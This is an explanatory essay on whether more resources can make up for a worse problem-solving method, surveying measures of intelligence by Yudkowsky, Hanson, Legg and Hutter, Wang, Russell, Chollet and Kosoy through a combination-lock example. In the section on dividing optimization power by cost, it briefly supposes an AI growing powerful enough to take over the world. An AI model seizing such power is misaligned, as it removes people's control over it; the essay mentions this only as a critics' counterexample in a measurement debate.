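# Can more resources make up for less intelligence in solving problems?

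## What are intelligence, resources and problem-solving ability?

An agent, which may be a person, a computer program or an organisation, solves more problems if it has better methods or more resources, such as time, faster machines, information or help. Computer science, economics and the theory of artificial intelligence all deal with the trade-off between the two. The practical questions are how much one can make up for a lack of the other, and whether some problems can't be solved without the right idea, however much time or machinery is available.

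A combination lock illustrates the trade between intelligence and resources. Suppose Karl and Ruth each want to open a lock with four dials of ten digits, which has 10,000 possible codes. Karl starts at 0000 and tries every code in turn. At two seconds a code, he needs at most 20,000 seconds, or about five and a half hours, and on average half that. Ruth spends the first twenty minutes working out how the mechanism works. In this model, pulling on the shackle jams one dial until it clicks at the correct digit, and only then does the next dial jam. She therefore has to test at most ten digits on each dial, or forty in all. At two seconds a digit, she opens the lock within eighty seconds of starting to turn the dials.

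Karl and Ruth use different *methods*. A *resource* is anything a method uses up or relies on, which here is mostly time. *Intelligence*, or cleverness, here means only the quality of the method. *Problem-solving ability* means which problems an agent solves, and how reliably, with the resources it actually has, so it depends on both the method and the resources. With a free afternoon, Karl is as able as Ruth to open this lock, but he is no cleverer than before.

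### Kinds of resource

With more serial time (time for one line of work to run on) or faster hands, Karl can get further down his list. Parallel help divides the list among several people. If Karl and ninety-nine friends each have a copy of the lock set to the same code, they can finish the list in 200 seconds, long before Ruth has understood the mechanism.

The same crowd is nearly useless to Ruth. Ten people with copies of the jammed dial could each test one digit at the same time, but nobody can feel for the second digit until the first is in place. They therefore need at least four rounds, and the other ninety people have nothing to do.

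Some calculations are like this all the way through. One example is to start with 3 and, a million times over, square the number and keep only its last four digits. Each squaring needs the previous result, so a hundred machines following this recipe are no faster than one. But from the second squaring onwards the results repeat every hundred steps, so the millionth result is the same as the hundredth, and someone who notices this can skip nearly all the work.

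Karl needs only enough memory to hold the last code he tried. If he forgets it and dials at random, the average number of tries doubles from about 5,000 to 10,000, and after 10,000 tries he still has only a 63% chance of having opened the lock. Memory can also substitute for time, because an agent that stores an answer doesn't have to work it out again. A commenter under Yudkowsky's *Aiming at the Target* (2008), an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, wonders whether an AI deciding between buying bread and baking it would recalculate the costs of petrol, ingredients and oven wear every time a price changed, or would rely on "cached results". A stored answer takes little work to use but can become outdated. The same commenter observes that people keep driving to the supermarket on Saturdays after it has stopped being the sensible thing to do.

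Data is another resource. If the paint on the first dial has worn away at 7, Karl has 1,000 codes left to try instead of 10,000. Computation can't always replace such a clue. If the owner picked the digits at random and Karl can neither see nor touch the lock, no amount of calculation will give him the code. Better thinking often can't make data arrive faster, either. A particle accelerator produces a limited number of collisions in a day, however good the physicists are.

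Karl could also use physical means, such as a bolt cutter, or social means, such as ringing the owner and asking. For social means, *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation*, an essay on how individual people come by power, borrows the novelist Patrick Rothfuss's distinction between inherent power, which is part of oneself, and granted power, which other people lend or give. The owner's trust is granted power. It may get the lock open faster than any method, but Karl can't gain it by working longer hours.

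There is no fixed rate for converting between all these resources. Nine extra people help Karl as much as ten times the time would, but they don't help at all with the squaring calculation. Strictly, one agent has "more resources" than another only if it has at least as much of every kind and more of some. In most interesting comparisons, each agent has more of at least one kind than the other.

### Early statements of the distinction

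In their Turing Award lecture of 1976, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence research, gave an account of intelligence that takes limited resources into account. They describe a machine with a problem, a space of possible answers and a test for those answers. The machine produces candidates one after another until one passes. If it has any control over the order, it should try to produce real solutions early, and it is intelligent to the extent that it succeeds. For a system with limited processing, they write, intelligence "consists in making wise choices of what to do next".

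If the lock's owner chose the digits at random, Karl's ascending order is as good as any other order of whole codes. If the owner probably used a birthday, Karl's order is a poor one, because someone who starts with the 366 possible dates can try them all in about twelve minutes. So an idea's value can be measured by how many tries it saves. Newell and Simon needed the limit because with unlimited tries every order eventually reaches the answer, and choosing the next step wisely gains nothing.

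Omohundro (2011), in *What is intelligence?*, gives the same reason for a much shorter definition. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro notes that others have counted over 70 definitions of intelligence, and settles on "the ability to solve problems using limited resources", because many tasks that seem to call for intelligence become easy with unlimited computation. He has precisely specified problems in mind, such as proving theorems, writing programs or designing faster hardware. Vaguer tasks can join them if one specifies the effect, and his example is to tell a story that makes Fred laugh. (Fred is a costly test, though. A lock will put up with 10,000 wrong codes, and Fred won't sit through 10,000 bad stories.)

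Omohundro's phrase doesn't specify how limited the resources must be. Karl with a free afternoon and Ruth with half an hour both solve the problem using limited resources, so the definition doesn't rank one above the other.

In *Aiming at the Target*, Yudkowsky pictures all possible outcomes as a target, with the outcomes an agent prefers nearer the centre. The more intelligent he believes an agent to be, the closer to the centre he expects it to hit. A commenter asked how this avoids conflating intelligence with power, since he would steer the world better if he were cleverer, but also if he were dramatically richer or better connected. One reply compared intelligence to the quality of an engine, which is separate from what the driver does with it, since one can drown a perfect car in a pool. This analogy distinguishes an agent's intelligence from a single unlucky result, but doesn't distinguish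 it from the agent's money and connections.

Another commenter proposed a cleaner way to separate intelligence from power, by comparing programs. If two agents with different source code have the same resources, meaning the same computers and tools, the one that gets more done in less time, or reaches a better outcome, is the stronger optimizer. If two copies of the same source code have different resources, the copy with more will dominate. The commenter therefore defined intelligence as the "cleverness of source code" and power as the available resources.

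This recipe is usable for software, because one can copy a program onto a different machine and hold everything else fixed. Nobody can do that with a person, whose method and memory sit in the same head. The commenter also claimed that a really clever agent can beat a stupid one even with a ludicrous handicap in resources, and that a stupid agent with powerful nanotechnology beats a clever one with human servants. Both claims may well be true, but they are assertions about imagined cases, and the commenter gave no rate at which intelligence and resources substitute for each other.

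The recipe doesn't fully resolve an objection raised in the same exchange. To judge intelligence after allowing for resources, one needs a separate way to estimate the resources and to compare very different sets of them. The objector imagined a new superintelligent AI that can act on the world only by talking to people, and a person carrying a lot of powerful weapons. He wrote that which of them has the better resources depends on the context and on how intelligent each of them is. If he is right, the value of a resource depends partly on the method that uses it.

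### Intelligence and power

*The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (Patel, 2026) describes a recent case of the same confusion. Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, defined intelligence in a conversation as "the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains". The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concedes the point, and adds that by this definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

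If we define intelligence more narrowly, as something like skill with abstract concepts and mental rotation, the most powerful people don't have the most of it either. Patel suggests, without giving figures, that extreme power may correlate with this skill even less than with height. He says people's intuitions are wrong because they were trained by games such as Go and Diplomacy, which isolate and reward strategic reasoning. Outside such games, power comes more from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. A president has enormous social means, and defining intelligence by goals achieved counts everything he achieves through them as his own intelligence.

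A reader of Patel's essay objected by asking whether Trump would be more effective at reaching his goals with ten more IQ points, and whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. The objection is fair, because the fact that the powerful aren't the cleverest shows that other inputs matter, but not how much cleverness adds when those inputs stay fixed. In another reply, under the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay, a commenter argued that Trump has authority but little sense of what it could achieve if combined with a deep knowledge of physics and technology. This is the same as the objector's point about the AI and the armed man, that the value of a resource depends on who holds it.

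Patel looks for the effect of intelligence in groups rather than individuals. He cites the economist Garett Jones for the claim that a person's IQ is only modestly correlated with their income, while a country's average IQ is strongly correlated with national outcomes. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, yet a country with many people like him built a global empire. If this is right, one person's intelligence can become part of everyone else's resources, which makes it even harder to count the two separately.

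What follows is mainly about computation and data, because researchers can count them and compare agents given equal amounts. Money, authority and trust are difficult to count, and nobody can give two agents the same amount of them.

### The budget curve

One result on one afternoon doesn't show whether Karl or Ruth has the better method. It is more informative to vary the budget and watch what happens. A *budget curve* is an agent's success plotted against the resources it is given. For the four-dial lock, with clock time as the budget, some points on the curves are these:

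| Time allowed | Karl | Karl, dialling at random | Karl with 99 friends | Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 min 20 s | 1% | 1% | 100% | 0% |
| 10 min | 3% | 3% | 100% | 0% |
| 22 min | 7% | 6% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 h 47 min | 50% | 39% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 h 34 min | 100% | 63% | 100% | 100% |

More time moves an agent along its existing curve, while a better idea changes the curve itself. The curve also depends on which resource is on the axis. If the budget were everyone's total working time, the hundred people would have no advantage over Karl alone, because together they spend the same 20,000 seconds dialling.

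The curves for Karl and Ruth cross. At ten minutes he has a small chance of success and she has none, because she is still studying the mechanism. Anybody who scored them by success at that budget would rank Karl as cleverer, which would be wrong unless, perhaps, ten minutes is all anyone ever gets. So it isn't obvious that ability divides into an intelligence part and a resource part, with one number for Ruth's method that holds whatever her budget. Several formal measures of intelligence try to provide such a number.

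Even if no such number exists, we can still ask how many more resources it takes to make up for a worse method. To be sure of opening the lock within the longest time Ruth could need, someone using Karl's method needs 16 people with copies of the lock. That number rises quickly as dials are added, to about 1,500 with six dials and about 147,000 with eight, while Ruth's time grows by only forty seconds for every two dials added.

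Not everyone would expect a good idea to beat trial and error in general. Willison (2007) posted a remark on his weblog warning people never to think they can design something better than what comes from "ruthless massively parallel trial-and-error with a feedback cycle". Yudkowsky describes natural selection, the prime example of such a process, as much slower than human intelligence but still powerful at optimization over geological time.

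The "feedback cycle" is an important part of that remark. When Karl tries a wrong code, he learns only that it is wrong. Ruth hears a click for every correct digit and keeps the digits she has found, and natural selection likewise keeps the chance changes that work. Yudkowsky estimates that without such feedback, trying one random arrangement of a car's atoms every Planck time (about 10<sup>-43</sup> seconds) would take many times the age of the universe to produce even a wheeled wagon. The number of tries needed to make up for a missing idea therefore depends on how much each failed attempt reveals. In the least helpful case, each complete answer gets only a yes or no, but even then a procedure called universal search puts an upper limit on the number of tries.

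## Can problem-solving ability be divided into intelligence and resources?

Dividing problem-solving ability into intelligence and resources would require a single number for each method's quality that stays the same at every budget, and a rule for predicting what the agent solves from that number and the budget. Researchers have proposed several relevant measures. Some divide results by the resources used, some ignore resources or fix the machine in advance, and one puts a price on every resource. Budget curves that cross, as Karl's and Ruth's do, are a problem for all of these measures.

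### Two methods whose budget curves cross

Suppose two methods solve the same kind of problem, and the size of a problem is a whole number n. Method A needs 2<sup>n</sup> steps, so the number of steps doubles each time n increases by one. Method B needs 10<sup>9</sup> × n steps, which is a billion even when n is 1 but grows only in proportion to n.

| Steps allowed | Largest size A solves | Largest size B solves |
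|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>6</sup> | 19 | none |
| 10<sup>9</sup> | 29 | 1 |
| 3.5 × 10<sup>10</sup> | 35 | 35 |
| 10<sup>12</sup> | 39 | 1,000 |

Suppose each method gets a single score, and the method with the higher score is meant to solve more on an equal budget. A solves more with a million steps, but B solves more with 10<sup>12</sup>, so no score that leaves out the budget can rank them correctly in both cases. The same is true of any two methods whose budget curves cross.

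One could average over budgets instead, but then the answer depends on how often each budget occurs. If one task in a hundred has a budget of 10<sup>12</sup> steps and the rest have a million, A reaches an average size of 19.2 and B reaches 10. If it is one task in fifty, A averages 19.4 and B averages 20. The average therefore depends on both the methods and a guess about how often each budget will occur.

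Crossing curves are less of a problem for an agent that knows both methods. If it gives half its steps to each, it reaches size 18 with a million steps, which is not far behind the better method, and size 500 with 10<sup>12</sup>, which is half of what B reaches. If it knows its budget in advance, it can pick the better method and lose nothing. Part of being clever is choosing a method that suits the time available. The single score still doesn't work, though, because two agents with different collections of methods can also have curves that cross.

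### Optimization power, and dividing it by cost

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky turned his picture of a target into a number. One takes all the possible outcomes and the agent's order of preference among them, and counts those that are at least as good as the outcome the agent achieved. Then

optimization power = log<sub>2</sub> (number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good as the one achieved).

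The result is measured in bits, and each additional bit means the target is half as large. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of achieving the second best of eight outcomes, which counts as two bits. Opening a four-dial lock, where one code in 10,000 works, counts as 13.3 bits.

Counting works only if the outcomes are separate items. Otherwise, one needs a measure, which is a rule that assigns a weight to each region of possibilities. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* uses a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing or acts as it would by default. The choice of distribution affects the result. If there was already an even chance of getting one of the two best outcomes, achieving the second best counts as only one bit.

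Optimization power doesn't count the resources used, so Karl and Ruth both get 13.3 bits. A commenter on *Optimization*, an earlier essay in Yudkowsky's series, pointed out that if nobody counts trials, time or other resources, the best algorithm is usually an exhaustive search, which looks at everything and so can't miss the best outcome.

Shane Legg, who was working on formal definitions of machine intelligence, raised a different objection in the same discussion. A tiny target in an enormous space can be trivial to find if the space slopes smoothly towards it, while a bigger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible. A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky's reply to his critics in the same series, gave an example. Suppose the task is to output ten million identical binary digits. Only two strings pass, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits, yet a few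 lines of code achieve it. Far more strings would play as a nice song when read as a music file, so writing a song counts as fewer bits, although it is much harder.

Yudkowsky replied that the digit problem looks easy because we see the pattern at once, without noticing that we have done the work of inventing the short program. The digit problem would be the harder one for somebody who submitted random strings to a tester and got back only a yes or no. He distinguishes the effort a problem seems to take from the optimization power of the solution. In the same way, he compares the chess champion Kasparov with the chess computer Deep Blue rather than with its programmers, who worked once and could then win as many games as they liked by pressing a button. This is a good defence of the bit count as a description of results, but it means accepting that the count doesn't measure intelligence.

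Yudkowsky suggested measuring intelligence by dividing optimization power by the resources used, which makes intelligence "efficient optimization". On this measure natural selection is stupid, because it took billions of years and a planet's worth of organisms to produce its designs. Ruth's ratio is higher than Karl's, and her lead grows with every dial added to the lock, even though neither changes method. The ratio therefore describes how efficient a method is on one particular problem.

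Even on one problem, the ratio changes with the amount of resources used. Someone who guesses at random N times can expect the best guess to be about a one-in-N result, which is log<sub>2</sub> N bits. A thousand guesses give about 10 bits, or 0.01 bits per guess. A million give about 20 bits, or 0.00002 bits per guess. By this measure, the same guesser is about 500 times less intelligent with a million guesses than with a thousand.

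Critics make the same point with an AI that doubles its optimization power every time its resources triple. After ten rounds, it has 1,024 times its original power and about 59,000 times its original resources, so its "intelligence" has fallen to less than 2% of what it was. Such an AI could become powerful enough to take over the world with an "intelligence" score close to zero.

Defenders of the ratio answered that any sensible agent with three times the resources could at least do its old job three times. This is true of separate jobs. Three people opening three different locks achieve 39.9 bits between them, exactly three times as much as one person. But a single problem can't be solved three times over, and tripling the number of random guesses at it adds only about 1.6 bits. Learning algorithms also typically gain less than proportionally from extra resources.

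It is also unclear what belongs in the denominator. A senior AI researcher once suggested to Yudkowsky measuring an AI system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. Yudkowsky thought this was backwards because he saw memory and speed as resources spent. He recalled the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that programmers should regard lines of code as "lines spent", not lines produced.

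But suppose a supercomputer thinks at the level of a third-grader, and a phone thinks at the level of a second-grader with a thousandth of the resources. Most people would still call the supercomputer more intelligent. And if hardware counts only as a resource, an AI can never become more intelligent by adding hardware, although being able to add it is arguably the greatest advantage an AI has over people.

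One suggested repair is to separate internal resources, such as memory and speed, from external ones, such as money and tools. Internal resources affect only which actions an agent chooses, while external ones affect which actions it can take or what those actions achieve. One then compares only agents that have the same actions available, so someone who solves a puzzle by bribing the examiner gets no credit for intelligence over someone who can't afford the bribe. But the boundary is hard to draw. A person without hands can't make notes while working on a problem, so it isn't clear whether hands are part of the problem-solver or one of its tools. If intelligence means only the quality of a method, no boundary is needed. Memory and speed are then resources, and the supercomputer has more ability than the phone without necessarily having a better method.

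In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky himself soon criticized the division as handwaving. In his counterexample, one mind gets 40 bits of optimization from a trillion operations, and another gets 80 bits from two trillion. Both get the same number of bits per operation, but he thinks the second mind is probably better designed. This makes sense because bits are logarithmic, so the 80-bit target is about a trillion times smaller than the 40-bit one, and the second mind hit it with only twice the work.

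He concluded that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. He would still rank human engineers above natural selection, because he expects they would produce far better designs if they had 3.85 billion years and 10<sup>44</sup> experiments. This ordering leaves some pairs unranked, including methods A and B.

### Ability as a production function

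The economist Robin Hanson objected to the ratio from the start. He said that dividing by the resources used made little sense, and that Yudkowsky should think in terms of a production function, the economist's description of how much output one gets from given inputs. Applied here,

ability = f(method, resources),

where f can have any shape. Doubling the resources may double the output, or add a little to it, or add nothing. A budget curve is this function with the method held fixed. Crossing curves cause no trouble, because nobody has to reduce a curve to one number.

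A production function also lets us define precisely how easily resources replace cleverness. Suppose an agent switches to a slightly worse method and adds just enough resources to keep its output the same. The replacement rate is the amount of extra resources needed per unit of quality lost, and it usually rises as the method gets worse. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, is the percentage change in the ratio of resources to method quality, divided by the percentage change in the replacement rate. If σ is high, the agent can change the mix a great deal before the replacement rate rises much.

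Economists often assume that σ is the same everywhere. With M for the quality of the method, R for resources and Y for output, the constant-elasticity formula is

Y = (a × M<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − a) × R<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>, with σ = 1 / (1 − ρ).

Here a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the method's weight. If a = ½ and the agent starts with one unit of each input, the output is 1. The table shows how many resources the agent needs to keep the output at 1 as its method gets worse.

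| Quality of method | Resources needed if σ = 2 | Resources needed if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1.22 | 1.33 |
| 0.6 | 1.50 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | no amount is enough |
| 0 | 4 | no amount is enough |

Replacement is easy with σ = 2, where four units of resources make up for having no method at all, and hard with σ = 0.5. The two columns hardly differ for a small loss of quality, but at half the original quality, even unlimited resources can't bring the output back to 1 in the hard case. Resources alone can produce any output when σ is above 1, while every level of output needs some minimum quality of method when σ is below 1. Someone who observes only small changes can easily miss which case applies. For AI research, where the inputs are researchers' work and computing power, estimates of σ fall on both sides of 1.

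Yudkowsky replied to Hanson that a rate of change also involves dividing by resources, because it is the additional output divided by the additional input. He also thought that production functions suit interchangeable goods. Computing cycles are interchangeable, but a second copy of a file is worth almost nothing once you have the first. He couldn't see how to count the inputs or the output if he wrote a unique essay by drawing on a thousand unique memories.

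Economists get around this by using market prices. Yudkowsky objected that this "just palms off the problem" on the traders who set the prices, since a society with stupid hedge funds has stupid valuations. One could instead try to infer the resources' relative values from the agent's own choices. Omohundro had argued that an AI that divides its computing power well would gain nothing by moving a unit of it between tasks, so all its tasks would share a common currency. But a mind might prefer two units of processing to one unit of memory either because any sensible agent would, or because it is bad at using memory. To tell which, one already has to know how intelligent the mind is.

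This is also the main difficulty with the production function. Hanson admitted that it is hard to decide which of a system's inputs and features count as its intelligence. The formula needs a number M for the quality of a method, and squaring every quality score would generally change σ, even though the methods would keep their order. For people one might use IQ, but Yudkowsky pointed out that the market value of IQ reflects only differences between humans, and asked how much anyone would pay a chimpanzee to run their hedge fund. The production function is the right general form, and it allows for every case in which the ratio fails. It describes how intelligence and resources combine, but to use it we need a separate way to measure intelligence.

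### Leaving resources out, or making scarcity part of the definition

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, don't count resources, so they don't divide by them. They start from the informal idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their formal version, the agent acts each turn, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. For example, the environment may toss two coins each turn and reward the agent for guessing the number of heads. If the coins are fair, the best an agent can do is always guess one head, which is right half the time.

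Legg and Hutter assume that the rewards in any environment μ add up to at most 1. They write V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup> for the total that agent π can expect there, and define universal intelligence as

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>.

The sum covers every environment with computable probabilities. K(μ), the environment's description length, is the number of bits in the shortest program that describes it. An environment with a 10-bit description therefore counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description.

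This weighting expresses Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *Universal Intelligence* illustrates it with the number sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people continue with 10, though the polynomial 2k<sup>4</sup> − 20k<sup>3</sup> + 70k<sup>2</sup> − 98k + 48 also fits all four numbers and gives 58 next. The correct answer on intelligence tests is 10, so people already score higher on them for preferring simple explanations.

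The weighting is disputed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Hibbard (2008) showed that the measure is biased unless one restricts the choice of universal machine, in effect the programming language used to measure the length of descriptions. Legg and Hutter note that changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits to any description. But the bits are in an exponent, so 20 extra bits make an environment count about a millionth as much. AIXI, the ideal agent with the highest possible score, depends on the same choice. No one can calculate Υ exactly either, because no program can compute K for every input. Legg and Veness (2011) say in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this is why building a practical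 test from Υ isn't straightforward.

The formula places no limit on what happens inside the agent, which matters more for dividing ability into two parts. It counts time only in turns. An environment can give less reward for opening a lock in 10,000 tries than in forty, so the measure can penalize extra trials. But it doesn't penalize thinking, so the agent may compute for a second or a billion years between turns. Since methods A and B can both solve problems of every size with unlimited steps, they get the same score.

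A table that lists what a clever agent would do in every possible situation gets the same score as that agent. Such a table is physically impossible. Even if its only input were a single video frame of a million values, with 256 possibilities for each, it would need 256<sup>1,000,000</sup> entries, and the observable universe has only about 10<sup>80</sup> particles. Some people would call the table intelligent if it could cure cancer and prove new theorems. Others would attribute the intelligence to whatever process filled it in.

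Legg and Hutter deliberately left resource limits out of their definition of intelligence because they considered it "either superfluous, or wrong" to add them. They argued that if somebody discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that machines built with it were intelligent. And if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain is smaller. The computer scientist Pei Wang, who defends the opposite view, quotes these reasons in his online book *A General Theory of Intelligence*.

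Wang defines an intelligent system as one that can work with insufficient knowledge and resources. Its hardware is finite, new tasks can arrive at any moment with their own deadlines, and it has to accept unexpected information, including information that conflicts with what it already has. Most programs don't meet this standard, even though they run on finite machines. If an algorithm takes three seconds to solve a problem, the user usually gets no result after two seconds, and waiting beyond three doesn't improve the result. When a disk is full, the user has to decide what to delete. Such programs have limited resources, but they only attempt tasks for which those resources are enough.

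Wang accepts that every theory idealises, but he objects that assuming unlimited resources leaves out one of the defining features of intelligence. He also argues that giving a limited system more resources doesn't necessarily make it more like an unlimited one. He concludes that once people know an algorithm for a problem and have the machines to run it, solving it no longer takes intelligence, only computation. He therefore thinks it is fair that people stop calling a problem "AI" as soon as somebody has solved it.

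Distinguishing ability from intelligence resolves much of this dispute. The clever rat and the human solve the same problems, so they have the same problem-solving ability, which is what Υ measures. The rat does it with a much smaller brain, so it may well have the better method. Legg and Hutter come close to this view when they write that chess "can be largely reduced to brute force search", and that our concept of intelligence will change as simple algorithms on powerful machines take over more tasks. If resources had no bearing on intelligence, there would be no reason to think less of a chess program for relying on brute force. Wang is right that scarce resources make good methods valuable, but his definition sets a condition that a system either meets or fails, so it doesn't measure how much better one system's method is than another's.

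### The best program for a given machine

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) fixing the machine first and then judging the program. A program is *bounded optimal* if no other program on the same machine would do better in the same environments, according to the same goals. The best program is the l that maximises V(l, M, E), where M is now the machine, E is the class of environments, and V is the expected value of what the agent achieves.

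This accounts for thinking time automatically. One of their examples is a machine that has to sort letters before a deadline. A very accurate program is no use if the letter has gone past before it finishes, so the best program makes some mistakes. Those mistakes aren't irrational, because no program could do better on that machine. Similarly, between methods A and B, A is better for a machine with a million steps before the deadline, and B is better for one with 10<sup>12</sup>. These results don't contradict each other, because the definition only compares programs on a given machine.

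The main objection to bounded optimality is that it is extremely demanding. The best program for a machine may be very hard to find, and a small change to the machine can make a different program the best one. Russell and Subramanian therefore also defined a looser standard, *asymptotic* bounded optimality. A program meets this standard if, for some fixed number k, it does at least as well on a machine k times faster as the best program does on the original machine, in all environments beyond a certain complexity.

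The number k is a rate of exchange between intelligence and resources. If k is 3, a machine three times as fast makes up for all the program's flaws. The standard also excludes programs for which no fixed k is enough. To match method B, method A needs a machine about 22,500 times as fast at size 50 and about 19 million times as fast at size 60. So there is no single exchange rate between A and B, though one can exist between two good programs.

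### Efficiency in the use of information

The AI researcher François Chollet divides by a different resource. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he argues that skill at a task tells us little about intelligence, because a developer can buy skill by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying huge amounts of training data. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some weighting terms, his measure for a range of tasks is the average of

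generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience).

Priors are the relevant knowledge the system has before it starts learning. Experience is the information it takes in while learning. Generalization difficulty is high if the system has to cope with situations its training doesn't prepare it for. So if two systems reach the same skill at the same task, and one needs a tenth as much prior knowledge and experience, it scores ten times as high.

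For learning systems, this is a great improvement on dividing by "resources" in general, because Chollet names the resources and measures them all as information. But by adding them together, he assumes that prior knowledge and experience are perfect substitutes, so that one unit of either always replaces one unit of the other. The measure also requires knowing what a system knew at the start, which is difficult to establish for a person because evolution has built in some of that knowledge.

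The denominator of Chollet's measure of intelligence doesn't include computing time. A system that is given three examples and then runs through billions of candidate programs until one fits them can score as well as a system that finds the answer immediately. Chollet mentions that time, energy and computation might be added. Without them, his measure separates intelligence from data but not from computing power.

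### A price for each resource

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in the mathematical theory of AI alignment, has proposed a measure called *goal-directed intelligence* that takes computation into account. It applies to a policy, a rule that selects an action given everything the agent has observed. In her model, a program writes out a circuit, which then runs the policy. Five parameters describe the complexity of this process.

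| Parameter | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Description complexity | The length of the program, in bits |
| Precomputation time | How long the program takes to write the circuit |
| Precomputation space | How much memory the program needs to do so |
| Computation time | The size of the circuit |
| Computation space | The memory the circuit needs, or its depth if that is greater |

For a trained AI system, the two precomputation parameters correspond to the cost of training, and the two computation parameters to the cost of running the trained model. Kosoy combines all five into one total:

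C = description + p<sub>1</sub> log(precomputation time) + p<sub>2</sub> (precomputation space) + p<sub>3</sub> log(computation time) + p<sub>4</sub> (computation space).

The numbers p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>4</sub> are the prices of the four resources, and a bit of description has a price of 1.

The total uses the logarithms of the times so that searching for information adds about as much as already having it. Suppose a policy needs a 20-bit password. Writing the password into the program adds 20 bits to its description. The program could instead try all 2<sup>20</sup> passwords, about a million of them. The base-2 logarithm of 2<sup>20</sup> is 20, so if log time has a weight of 1, the search also adds about 20 to the total. If the total used raw time, the search would add about a million, and no policy that involved any search could have a low total. In general, each extra bit that the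 program has to find by brute force doubles the search time, which adds about as much to the total as writing that bit into the program.

To judge a policy π, one looks for a goal and a set of beliefs that would explain it. The goal is a utility function U, which scores whole histories. The beliefs are a prior ζ (zeta) over environments. The policy has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there is some U and some ζ for which every policy π′ that does as well as π, by the standard of U and ζ, satisfies

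C(π′) ≥ D(ζ<sub>0</sub>‖ζ) + C(U) + g.

C(U) is the complexity of the goal. D(ζ<sub>0</sub>‖ζ) measures, in bits, how far the beliefs differ from a standard prior ζ<sub>0</sub> that favours environments with a low C. Suppose D(ζ<sub>0</sub>‖ζ) is 30, C(U) is 70, and the least complex policy that does as well has a complexity of 160. Then g is 160 − 30 − 70 = 60. So g measures how much harder a goal is to achieve than to state.

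The inequality has to include the goal and the beliefs because otherwise any behaviour could be made to look intelligent. A sceptic pointed out that for every policy there is a utility function that rewards the agent only for following that policy exactly. Kosoy replied that such a utility function is about as complex as the policy, so g is near zero. A policy scores highly only if a simple goal explains complex behaviour.

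Goal-directed intelligence (g) is closely related to optimization power. If we fix the goal and beliefs, treat policies as the possible outcomes and give each policy the weight 2<sup>−C</sup>, then g is essentially the number of bits in Yudkowsky's formula. Also, g is less sensitive than Υ to the choice of programming language, which can change g only by a fixed amount.

Kosoy's prices handle the crossing curves well, because the definition always uses the policy with the lowest total price that does the job. If computation time has a price of 1 and everything else is ignored, the total is n for method A and about 30 + log<sub>2</sub> n for method B. For problems of size 19, that is 19 for A and about 34 for B. For size 1,000, it is 1,000 for A and about 40 for B. A is therefore selected for small problems and B for large ones.

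But g doesn't measure how efficiently an agent uses resources. Two agents that always do the same thing have the same policy, and so the same g, even if one uses a thousand times as much computing power. Resources serve as a unit for the difficulty of the achievement, so g belongs with the measures of ability. It also depends on the prices assigned to computing resources, which the theory doesn't specify. Kosoy expects, but hasn't proved, that raising these prices can't lower g by more than a fixed amount, so an agent that is very intelligent at low prices would still be very intelligent at high ones. How hard it is to calculate g for a given policy is an open problem.

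### When one number is enough

Dividing ability into intelligence and resources works well in some cases. If one method solves at least as much as another at every budget, and more at some, we can call it the better method without specifying a budget. With several resources, this has to hold for every combination. A method that saves time by storing long tables might solve more than another method on a machine with a large memory, but less on one with a small memory.

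Such an order doesn't measure how much better one method is than another. We can measure that only if the advantage is the same multiple at every budget. Suppose method B′ needs 5 × 10<sup>8</sup> × n steps, half as many as B. At any budget, B′ solves exactly the problems B would solve with twice as many steps. We can then give B′ a quality of 2 and B a quality of 1, and multiply quality by budget to predict which problems each solves. In this case, ability is the product of intelligence and resources. Many improvements to programs work this way, at least roughly, because they remove the same share of the work from every problem.

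In the remaining case, everyone has the same resources. An IQ test gives everyone the same time and forbids calculators and reference books, so it can rank people without a theory of how time and intelligence combine. Computer Go contests where entrants bring their own hardware rank each program and its machine together, so the winner may just have had a faster computer. Even a fair ranking applies only to the amount of resources that the contestants had.

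## How much computation does it take to replace an idea?

An agent that lacks the right idea can still try everything, as Karl does with the lock, as long as it can tell when it has succeeded. In 1956 the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby proposed using this principle to build machines that solve problems too hard for their designers. He couldn't say in general how long the search would take. Universal search, which the mathematician Leonid Levin described in 1973, puts an upper limit on the time, and that limit doubles with each extra bit needed to write down the missing idea.

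### Ashby's intelligence amplifier

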